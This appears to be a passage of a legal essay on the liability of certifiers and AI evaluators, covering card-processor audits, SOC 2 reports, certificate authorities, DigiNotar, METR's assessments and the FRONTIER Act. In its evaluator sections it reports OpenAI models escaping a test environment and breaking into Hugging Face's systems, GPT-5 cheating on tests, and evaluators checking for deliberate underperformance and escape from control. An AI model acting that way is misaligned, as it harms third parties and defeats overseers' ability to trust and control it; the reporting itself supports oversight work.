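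A buyer who relies on a certificate may also be bound by the terms under which it was issued. Hellenic bought a ship classed by the Norwegian society DNV, found serious defects, and sued DNV in Texas, citing the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Otto Candies*. DNV's contract with the seller incorporated its rules, which required lawsuits to be brought in Oslo. In 2006 the Fifth Circuit held Hellenic to that clause, although it had never signed the contract, because it could not claim the benefit of DNV's classification and reject the conditions attached to it. An evaluator could try the same argument with a clause capping its liability at its fee. A judge might well refuse to enforce the cap, because it would remove most of the claim, whereas DNV's clause only determined where the claim would be heard. Even so, an integrator should ask to see the evaluator's contract before relying on its result.

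### The card processor that was certified as secure

Merrick Bank, based in Utah, handled card payments for about 125,000 merchants. In January 2004 it agreed to use CardSystems to process those payments. Visa and MasterCard made banks like Merrick reimburse them for losses that a processor caused, so Merrick would not let CardSystems handle any transactions until CardSystems was certified under Visa's security rules.

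CardSystems hired Savvis to assess it. In June 2004 Savvis reported to CardSystems and Visa that CardSystems had "implemented sufficient security solutions" and followed "industry best practices" (quoted in the Hunton Privacy Blog's *liability for data security auditors*, 2009). Visa listed CardSystems as compliant, and Merrick let it start work.

In May 2005 CardSystems told Merrick that hackers had broken in. The hackers had access to as many as 40 million card numbers. According to Merrick's complaint, investigators found that CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years, including when Savvis approved the company, and that its firewalls were inadequate. Merrick also argued that the assessors had spent at most three days on site, all in 2003. InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009) reports that the bank said it had paid the card networks $16 million,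 which went to the banks that had issued the cards.

Merrick sued Savvis for negligence and negligent misrepresentation in Missouri on 12 May 2008, according to The Green Sheet's *Will Merrick's lawsuit affect PCI auditors?* (2009). Digital Transactions reported that a judge there refused to dismiss the case that December but agreed to move it to Arizona. Savvis then asked the Arizona court to reject the claims based on the written allegations alone. The judge had to assume those allegations were true, and she let the case continue (*Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al*, District of Arizona, 2010).

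Savvis argued that if Merrick had already committed itself to CardSystems, the report could not have influenced it, and if it had not, Merrick was just one of countless banks that might have used CardSystems some day. The judge found that Merrick fell between the two, because it had an arrangement that would take effect only when CardSystems passed. The report therefore did influence Merrick, and few banks were in that position. Merrick's lawyers put the number at seven.

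The same court had already dismissed a claim that Cumis, an insurer of credit unions that had issued some of the stolen cards, had brought over the same report. Those credit unions had lost money too, but nothing distinguished them from the other institutions in the Visa and MasterCard systems. They had not been waiting for the report and had made no decision that depended on it.

Savvis had stamped every page of the report "CONFIDENTIAL", "Prepared for CardSystems" and "Not for redistribution", and argued that this proved it had not meant to guide outsiders. The judge refused to end the case early on that basis, partly because Merrick said CardSystems was its agent, and partly because evidence of normal industry practice might show that everyone expected banks to use these reports. The stamp was also weaker than a Bannerman clause because it restricted copying but did not disclaim responsibility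 to a bank that relied on Savvis's conclusion.

No published ruling appears to decide whether Savvis was careless or whether better security would have kept the hackers out. The case shows that a claim like Merrick's can survive a motion to dismiss in a state that follows section 552, but not that it would win at trial. InfoLawGroup thought in 2009 that surviving dismissal alone might change who bears the risk in the card industry, but few banks followed Merrick's example.

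### The banks that sued Trustwave

In late 2013 hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target. Two banks that had issued cards, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, sued Target and the security company Trustwave in March 2014. They alleged that Trustwave had scanned Target's network in September 2013 and told the retailer it had found no vulnerabilities. Trustwave's chief executive replied that Target had not outsourced its data security to Trustwave. Both banks dropped the suit within days.

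The banks would have had trouble with section 552 anyway. Like the credit unions that Cumis insured, they had issued cards that customers could use at any shop, and they had not made anything conditional on Trustwave's approval. Banks later recovered about $39 million in a settlement with Target. Target was a simpler defendant because it had held the stolen data.

Trustwave faced a different kind of claim in 2018, when two insurers of the payment company Heartland sued to recover $30 million they had paid out after an earlier breach. Because Heartland had been Trustwave's client, the insurers could sue in its place and rely on its contract with Trustwave. An evaluator can face the same kind of claim from an insurer that has paid a developer's losses.

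### Reports that name their readers

American accountants deal with this risk partly by listing the permitted readers in the report. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

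Under the standard wording, only the company itself and specified parties who know enough to understand the report should use it. These parties typically include existing and prospective customers, business partners and regulators. Companies usually make customers sign a confidentiality agreement before showing them the report.

This excludes everyone else, but it may help the readers on the list. An auditor that names prospective customers as intended users cannot easily deny that it meant to guide them. It can still argue that they are too large and changeable a group, and that it knew nothing about any particular purchase. A customer would weaken both arguments by making sure the auditor knew about its purchase, as Otto Candies' broker apparently did with NKK for the ferry.

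SOC 2 reports also list steps that customers must take themselves, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave. A customer that skipped one of these steps would struggle to blame the auditor for a resulting breach.

A SOC 3 report covers the same subject for the general public. It contains the auditor's opinion and a short description of the system but omits the detailed tests and results, and the company can post it on its website. The restricted report is more useful to an integrator because its tests and results are better evidence about the product, and its limited readership makes it a better basis for a lawsuit.

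As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held an auditor liable to an outsider for a careless SOC 2 report. The suit against Delve may produce a ruling on fabricated security reports. But the contractors who are suing would normally fall outside a SOC 2 report's list of named readers, which typically includes business customers such as Mercor.

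## Certificate authorities: liability for digitally signed statements

A certificate authority signs statements that are usually read only by software. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must verify that the cryptographic key it receives belongs to the bank. The bank therefore asks a certificate authority to check its identity and issue a certificate, which Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), a Dutch court, described as essentially a computer file that links a key to an identifiable party. The authority signs the file with its own private key. The browser contains a list of authorities that its maker trusts and checks the signature before opening the page, so the user rarely learns which authority vouched for the site.

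An AI evaluator's signed result could work the same way. An integrator might program its systems to install a new version of a model only if a file signed by a particular evaluator reports a refusal rate of at least 99%. Nobody would read the file or any disclaimer in it. The integrator could easily prove from its own logs that the score caused the installation. But the evaluator could argue that it was unreasonable to act on a report through software that ignored the report's limits. No court appears to have settled this.

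Certificate authorities vouch for much less than most AI evaluators would. For an extended-validation certificate, the authority makes additional checks on a company's legal existence and identity. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) state that this certificate gives no assurance that the company is honest or "safe" to do business with. A fraudster with a properly registered company can therefore hold an accurate certificate. An evaluator that signs "adequately safe" is vouching for an AI system's behaviour, which is much harder to check than a company's legal existence and identity.

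### Terms that users accept without seeing them

Certificate authorities have no ordinary contract with a website's visitors, so they publish "relying-party agreements" that are supposed to bind them. Under Sectigo's *Relying Party Agreement*, anyone who uses the company's services for checking certificates has given "unmodified acceptance of this Agreement". A browser can contact such a service automatically, so a person could supposedly accept the contract just by opening a web page.

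The user gives up almost all claims against Sectigo and receives a limited warranty in return. Sectigo promises only that it took reasonable care in following its own checking process. To be paid, a claimant must meet several conditions, including these:

- The claimant is an individual, not a company.
- The loss came from an online transaction with a licensed bank or similar institution.
- The claimant had read and accepted the agreement before using the certificate.
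- The claimant applies within 30 days of when they should have discovered the problem, and while the certificate is still valid.

Under Sectigo's wording, revoking a certificate ends the period for making claims. This could defeat a valid claim, because an authority that discovers it has certified an impostor should revoke the certificate at once. For most types of certificate, the maximum payment is $5,000 or $10,000 per transaction.

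DigiCert, another authority, offers a stronger warranty, promising that the verified information was accurate when it finished its checks. It has also put a notice inside its EV certificates stating that any use "constitutes acceptance" of terms that limit its liability. Few users would open a certificate and find the notice.

American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that people had no real chance to see. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold users to a licence they would have seen only by scrolling past the download button. But in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the same court enforced terms against Verio, which searched Register.com's database every day and knew the terms. Someone browsing the web is more like the users in *Specht*, while an integrator that deliberately sets its software to trust an evaluator's key, after its lawyers have read the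 evaluator's terms, is more like Verio.

Even if the agreement did not bind the user, the user would still have to prove negligent misrepresentation, usually without having seen the certificate. The authority could also argue that its published terms, even if they were not a contract, warned people not to rely on the certificate.

### The industry's $2,000 minimum

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary association of certificate authorities and browser makers. Under version 2.0.4 of its *EV Guidelines*, an authority may not limit its liability to less than $2,000 per customer or relying party for each EV certificate. The previous version dates from July 2026, so this minimum is still current.

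The minimum liability cap covers only "legally recognized and provable claims". It therefore stops an authority from setting a very low cap, but does not give anyone a right to sue. Proving reliance on an EV certificate has also become harder since 2019, when Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying the verified company name in the address bar. Sectigo's refusal to pay companies anything looks hard to reconcile with the minimum, unless another Sectigo document preserves the minimum or the company has no legally recognised claim.

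The minimum of $2,000 per person has no overall limit, though some members of the CA/Browser Forum tried to add one. The draft in *Change in liability for EV certificates* (2017) would have kept the minimum but let an authority cap its total liability at $100,000 per certificate, enough to pay 50 people in full. The Forum's list of adopted changes does not include the proposal.

### Utah's limit inside the certificate

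Utah tried to settle these questions by statute. Its Digital Signature Act, the first in any American state, became law on 9 March 1995, according to the law review article *Misplaced Priorities*. State licensing was optional for authorities, but FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* explains that licensed authorities received favourable liability rules.

Under the 1996 version of Utah's Digital Signature Act, a licensed certificate authority could state a "recommended reliance limit" in each certificate. Suppose the limit was $10,000, and a seller shipped $50,000 of goods to an impostor whom the authority had carelessly certified. The seller could recover at most $10,000 from the authority, and nothing for lost profits. If the authority had followed the Act's rules and a thief then used a customer's stolen key, the authority owed nothing.

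A stated liability limit is more useful to a reader than a general disclaimer because it shows how much liability the authority will accept. The authority could charge more for a higher limit, and the seller's software could refuse any order above it. The limit also addresses part of Cardozo's objection in *Ultramares*, since the authority knows in advance how much it could owe on a claim.

In a critique posted to a mailing list, Keith (1996) pointed out that the Act capped the authority's liability at a fixed amount but exposed ordinary users to unlimited liability if their keys were stolen. These users also had to prove that they had not been careless. Legislators who cap one party's liability also have to decide who bears the rest of the loss.

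Other states considered similar laws. A bill in the Hawaii State Legislature defined "certify" as declaring that all the material facts in a certificate are true. Under that definition, a certificate authority could hardly argue that it had given only an opinion. A law on AI evaluations could define a signature in the same way, at least for measurements.

The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* records that the repeal of Utah's Act took effect on 1 May 2006. No reported case appears to have tested the Act's reliance limit, so the repeal is poor evidence that the limit had failed. More likely, the Act had become unnecessary, because in 2000 Utah had adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises electronic signatures without requiring a licensed authority. That same year, the Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) removed the state's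 own obligation to act as a certificate authority.

### Presumed fault in the European Union

The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation covers certificate authorities and other "trust service providers". Under Article 13, a provider must compensate anyone it harms, intentionally or negligently, by breaking the regulation. The claimant normally has to prove intention or negligence. But if the provider is "qualified", meaning that it has passed an official assessment and a government body supervises it, the law presumes it was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

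A Utah licence reduced a certificate authority's liability, whereas EU law makes claims against qualified providers easier to win by presuming that they were at fault. The presumption makes sense because the provider has the records that show what it checked, as an AI evaluator usually does. The claimant must still prove that the provider broke the regulation and that this caused the harm.

A provider can limit how its service may be used, and it is not liable for harm from uses that exceed those limits if it told its customers about them in advance and third parties can recognise them. Evrotrust's *Liability* describes how one qualified provider puts such limits in its terms. An evaluator could similarly write "version 4.1 only; not for medical advice" into its signed file. Unlike a Bannerman clause, this would leave the evaluator responsible to outsiders for the uses it had approved.

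The EU amended Article 13 with effect from 20 May 2024. The new text, which appears in Better Regulation's *Article 13 Liability and burden of proof* (2024), gives people a right to seek compensation for non-material harm as well as financial loss. It also makes providers liable "notwithstanding" the paragraph on use limits, where the original made them liable "without prejudice to" it. Read literally, the new wording could weaken the protection that use limits give providers, although it would be odd to keep the paragraph if it no longer had any effect. No court appears to have decided the point.

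Article 13 also applies to qualified website certificates. Sectigo's agreement caps payments for these at $10,000 per transaction, but a European claimant could argue that a private agreement cannot override the regulation in this way.

### The DigiNotar attack

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority used by government departments, notaries and bailiffs. The accounting firm PwC assessed it against a European technical standard and certified it in November 2010. VASCO, an American security company, bought it two months later.

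*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack on the certificate authority DigiNotar. A hacker entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and made the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed one for Google. In August someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, which may have exposed their messages and passwords.

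The false certificates passed every signature check because the hacker had used DigiNotar's own keys. Fox-IT identified 531 of them but could not rule out others. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers that issued the certificates, and someone had tampered with the logs. A false certificate could also carry the same serial number as a genuine one. As a result, nobody could safely trust any certificate from those servers. An evaluator that stores its test logs on the computer that signs its results would have the same weakness.

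DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September 2011. The Dutch state claimed €8.7 million for replacing certificates and other costs, but Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, doubted that the claim would ever be paid. There is no known award to any of the Iranian users.

VASCO recovered some money because it had a contract with DigiNotar's former owners. They had guaranteed that DigiNotar had taken all reasonable steps to secure its systems, and an Amsterdam court found that it had not, as Advocatie reported. According to VASCO Data Security (2017), the court awarded VASCO about €4.1 million plus interest in July 2014, and VASCO settled for about €2.3 million that November. DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee also threatened to sue the company's directors, but had apparently not done so by March 2017.

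None of the three legal designs would have helped the Iranian users much. Sectigo's warranty would not cover them, because they lost privacy rather than money in a bank transaction. Under Utah's system, the hacker who created the certificate could also have set its reliance limit. European law in 2011 already presumed fault for qualified certificates, but the Google certificate was an ordinary one, a type the Dutch regulator did not supervise.

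The users affected by the DigiNotar breach would have a better claim under today's Article 13 of the eIDAS Regulation, since they could seek compensation for non-material harm. They would have to prove negligence, but they could cite Fox-IT's finding that the servers issuing certificates had no antivirus software. Even if they won, they would have to collect from a bankrupt company. If the EV minimum of $2,000 per user had applied, liability to the 300,000 users would have come to $600 million. The CA/Browser Forum requires authorities that issue EV certificates to carry at least $5 million in professional liability insurance, unless they have enough money to insure themselves. Divided among the users, $5 million would have paid each of them less than $17.

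PwC's role was the closest to an AI evaluator's. It withdrew its certification of DigiNotar on 21 September, more than three weeks after the attack became public, and gave DigiNotar's bankruptcy as the reason. There is no known lawsuit against PwC by people who relied on DigiNotar. An evaluator needs a faster way to withdraw a signed result, because the signature will still pass the cryptographic check after the evaluator no longer believes the result. Certificate authorities publish lists of revoked certificates for this purpose. An integrator that failed to check a similar list of withdrawn results would struggle to show that its reliance was reasonable.

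### What removal from browsers achieved

Virus Bulletin's *Diginotar declared bankrupt* (2011) reports that most browser and operating-system makers had removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities before it went bankrupt. They could do this without proving negligence or finding a court with jurisdiction over the parties. Once a user installed the update that removed DigiNotar, the browser rejected its false certificates, including any that investigators had not found. A lawsuit could have compensated past victims but could not have protected other users that quickly.

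Removal also hurt DigiNotar's customers, whose genuine certificates stopped working. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request. When the regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of qualified certificates, organisations of notaries and bailiffs asked a court to let their members keep using their certificates until they had replacements. The court refused. In 2013 Rechtbank Rotterdam upheld the regulator's decision, holding that it did not matter whether anyone had misused a qualified certificate, because nobody could guarantee any longer that the certificates were reliable.

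Browser makers can also stop trusting an authority for reasons other than a hack. In 2024 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority, after years of compliance failures.

This sanction is powerful because a few browser makers decide which authorities billions of people trust. AI evaluators do not appear to face anything comparable yet. A cloud platform that sells access to many models could create something similar by accepting results only from evaluators on an approved list and removing any evaluator that signed a false result. Evaluators would then have a strong reason to be careful even if every result carried a disclaimer. But an integrator that had lost money would still need a legal claim to recover it.

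## What AI evaluators put their names to now

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests the most capable AI models and publishes its findings. Its recent reports are mainly about severe risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control. An integrator usually has a more ordinary question, such as whether a model will give its customers wrong answers. That difference would weaken many claims against METR, whether or not it had been careful.

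### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

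Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion rests partly on METR's calculation that Anthropic's index, which combines many test scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

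The overall figure of "about twice" is a judgement, because METR also weighed evidence it could not publish. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. A claimant would therefore struggle to prove the conclusion false. An arithmetic mistake behind the 1.9 would be easier to prove, but the claimant would need Anthropic's internal scores to find it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that these details were confidential and might help its competitors speed up. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

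The redactions could help either side in a lawsuit. CalPERS's reliance on the credit ratings was reasonable partly because nobody would show it the underlying portfolio, and METR's readers cannot see the underlying evidence either. But METR told its readers what was missing and how much it mattered, whereas the rating agencies' general disclaimers did not reveal that the ratings might lack a proper basis. METR's readers would therefore find it harder to argue that an omission had misled them.

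The report's suggested citation lists METR, not an individual, as the author. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens (units of model use), which it used mostly to analyse data. Working for free would not necessarily protect METR from liability, because section 552 covers information supplied in the course of a business or profession, and evaluating AI is METR's profession. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* had not charged for its reference either. An evaluator that charges nothing also has no fee to put towards insurance or a reserve.

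An evaluator that refuses payment can still face pressure from the developer, which can deny it future access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

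### Second opinions on a developer's own report

METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR read a private version in which, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was a speedup of just below two times and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

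METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low in mid-July, but METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that reads the private version of a report knows what the public version leaves out. If METR had endorsed the public wording without mentioning its doubts, its position would have resembled that of the rating agencies in *Abu Dhabi*, whose analysts privately questioned the ratings they issued.

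METR (2026) was more critical of the equivalent section in Anthropic's February report. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. This is a judgement about an argument, so it could be correct even if every model involved was safe, and an integrator would be wrong to read it as a test result.

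The February section also relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR wrote that it "did not review the appropriateness of excluding this information from the report". A sentence like this limits liability more precisely than a general disclaimer, because it excludes one specific task and leaves the evaluator responsible for the rest.

Evaluators sometimes cannot do all the work they would like to do. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that the investigators could not question the model involved and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents,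 which were often unreliable. The auditors in *Ultramares* had to answer for their junior accountant's work, and a court would probably hold an evaluator responsible for its software in the same way. It would help the evaluator to tell readers that the agents were unreliable, and help more to check a sample of their work.

### An evaluation in OpenAI's system card

A system card describes a developer's model and the tests it went through before release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a section on METR's evaluation, and METR published its own account.

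METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists among its main findings that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming in tests. METR based this judgement partly on an AI review of the model's written reasoning. That review also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

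Anyone who relies on the evaluation is therefore relying partly on OpenAI's answers. Sato, writing for METR in an online discussion, said the redactions covered details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. But outsiders cannot tell which of OpenAI's answers METR could have checked for itself. This matters because in *Bathurst* S&P was at fault for accepting a volatility figure that it could easily have calculated.

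The same discussion shows how easily a report can leave unclear which model was tested. METR had tested a version called gpt-5-thinking. Sato agreed it would be good to specify this and pointed out that OpenAI's system card was clearer. An integrator that had built on a different GPT-5 model would have had no result for its own system, and might not have known.

METR must have expected OpenAI's customers to read the card. That is probably not enough under section 552, because a card anyone can read does not single out a limited group or a particular transaction. METR describes its mission as informing the public, which puts an integrator in much the same position as Caparo, the company that used an audit for a purpose the auditors had not accepted. If the card listed its permitted readers, as accountants' SOC 2 reports do, the customers on the list would have a better argument.

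### Certificates and New York's hiring audits

Some AI certificates cover a company's policies and procedures rather than its model's behaviour. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that Schellman, an accredited certification firm, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. TÜV Rheinland relied on the same distinction between procedures and product in its defence over the PIP implants, and an integrator whose chatbot gave dangerous advice would face the same argument from the certifier.

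Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job candidates to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 200 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, the ratio is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. American regulators tend to look more closely at a ratio below 0.8.

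The law does not require the employer to fix or stop using a tool with a poor ratio, so an accurate audit can report a serious problem and still satisfy the law. Suppose the auditor miscounts and reports 0.87, and the employer keeps using the tool and loses a discrimination lawsuit. If the employer commissioned the audit, it can sue the auditor for breach of contract, which an integrator usually cannot do. A rejected candidate has no contract with the auditor and would have trouble showing a loss from relying on the published ratio.

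*Code & conduct* (Groves 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that the law had failed to create a strong auditing system. The researchers could find only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. One reason was that the law covered only tools that were the main factor in a hiring decision or outweighed the others, and employers could claim that theirs did not qualify. Lobbying had narrowed the law's scope. The final version also placed the duty on the employers using the tools, whereas an early version had placed it on the companies that made them.

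Auditors told the researchers that getting data was their greatest obstacle. The law also set no clear standards for what an auditor should do, so a court would find it hard to decide whether an auditor had been careless. The law defined the test itself more clearly, since every auditor had to calculate the same kind of ratio, which another auditor with the same data could check. Groves also reports that auditors described companies adopting broader safeguards because of the law.

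The table compares these audits with three of METR's assessments.

| Assessment | Main finding | Type | What the evaluator used | What readers lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | Unlikely to be underperforming deliberately | Judgement | Tests, the model's reasoning, OpenAI's answers | Checklist wording, longer reasoning extracts |
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 report | Conclusion not adequately supported | Judgement | The report and some non-public evidence | Internal tests and monitoring data |
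| METR on acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Progress about twice as fast | Measurement and judgement | Internal data and interviews | Most of the most informative evidence |
| Bias audit under Local Law 144 | Impact ratios between groups | Measurement | Data on the tool's selections | Any assurance that the employer will fix a bias |

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that every auditor state how much confidence its conclusion deserves, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, appear below.

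| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, plus limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, internal records, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas it did not sample | $1 million or more |
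| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and the top two levels in 2027 at the earliest. METR's work at Anthropic included the interviews and internal records typical of AAL-2 but not the direct access to the models that even AAL-1 assumes, so it does not fit neatly into the scheme.

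If a report states that the audit was done at AAL-1, a court would probably judge the auditor by what a competent auditor could find in a few weeks. An integrator could not reasonably treat the auditor's report as proof that the developer had hidden nothing. The stated level would not excuse the auditor for ignoring an obvious warning sign, such as the missing gel purchases in the PIP case.

The sample conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give for each level would also create different legal risks. At AAL-1, the auditor reports finding "no evidence" that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That statement can be true even if the system is dangerous, so a claimant would probably have to challenge what it implied about how well the auditor had searched. At AAL-2, the auditor states that it reproduced the developer's own tests and confirmed that the developer followed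 its release rules. Anyone with the records can check that statement. The *Ultramares* auditors faced a fraud claim over a similarly checkable statement, that the balance sheet agreed with the accounts.

Evaluators disagree about how much of this work can consist of checking claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that developers do not make standardised, cleanly testable claims, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. If she is right, signed results on the most serious risks will remain mostly judgements for now, and claimants will struggle to prove them false or careless.

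### Independence and protection from lawsuits

Brundage and colleagues say that lead auditors should hold no direct shares in the developer and that audit firms should not depend heavily on one client. In other fields, the warning level is often 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client, but they accept that AI may need a higher level because there are so few leading developers. They also recommend waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers.

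They do not think making the fee independent of the result is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable finding to bring more work. They call for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that do not depend directly on the developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must pay.

They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, as some American bills would require. They cite evidence that signatures improved financial audits, although the Dutch and American studies were less encouraging. They add that a signature might discourage a lead auditor from lending its name to work that a subcontractor really did.

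On liability, they recommend "targeted safe harbors", meaning legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith. They would limit the protection to auditors that followed established best practices, and they want to avoid leaving a "liability gap". Much would depend on who wrote the practices. Demanding practices would work much like an ordinary duty of care, but if the practices were only a short checklist, an auditor could complete it, miss an obvious danger and owe nothing to an integrator that relied on the result.

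### Contracts and insurance

Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, announced that it had helped METR negotiate the agreements for an assessment of four developers. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements and that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has drafted standard terms. The Forum's terms forbid payment that depends on the result and require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

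AI companies are now signing more of these contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

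Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing legal protections before such work starts. They would give the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would control the text, so the developer could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information, though METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered.

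For an integrator, the most important terms are those covering a wrong result. A cap on the evaluator's liability limits what the developer can recover. The developer may also promise to cover claims against the evaluator. This indemnity could give the evaluator money to pay an integrator, but it would be worth little if the developer had gone bankrupt.

An evaluator could insure itself instead, but insurers have been wary of AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for professional liability policies that covers claims arising from anyone's use or development of AI. Its literal wording could leave an AI evaluator uninsured for its main business. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies cover injury and property damage, so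 the exclusions matter more to an injured user than to an integrator with a financial loss. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks.

Even a policy without an AI exclusion may not cover every promise the evaluator makes. Professional policies commonly exclude liability that the insured took on by contract and would not otherwise have had. An evaluator that signs a reliance letter for an integrator may be taking on such liability, so both should check the policy first. Many of these policies also cover only claims made while they are in force. If an integrator discovers a mistake three years after the evaluation, its claim can be covered only if the evaluator has kept its insurance until then.

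## American AI laws and bills: required signatures and immunity from suit

In 2026 American legislators began writing laws that would require some AI developers to hire an evaluator and the evaluator to sign its findings. Several of these laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a government licenses or designates. Congress is considering a bill that would require IVOs to sign a demanding certificate but would protect them from almost every lawsuit over an AI catastrophe. California has passed a law that doesn't require IVOs to sign such a certificate or protect them from those lawsuits.

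### Two kinds of evaluator in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on 23 July with five cosponsors. In June, he and one cosponsor, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, had released an earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

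According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Congress does not appear to have passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026.

The bill applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. It sorts their developers by size, measured over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

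Section 4 requires every large developer to hire an auditor once a year to check whether the developer followed its published safety framework. Section 5 also requires a very large developer to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether that framework and the developer's safeguards are adequate. Both the auditor and the IVO sign their reports, but only the IVO gets immunity.

"Adequate" here means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only three kinds of contribution: helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escaping human control. An IVO could therefore approve a model that regularly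 gives a bank's customers wrong answers.

### What the lead partner certifies

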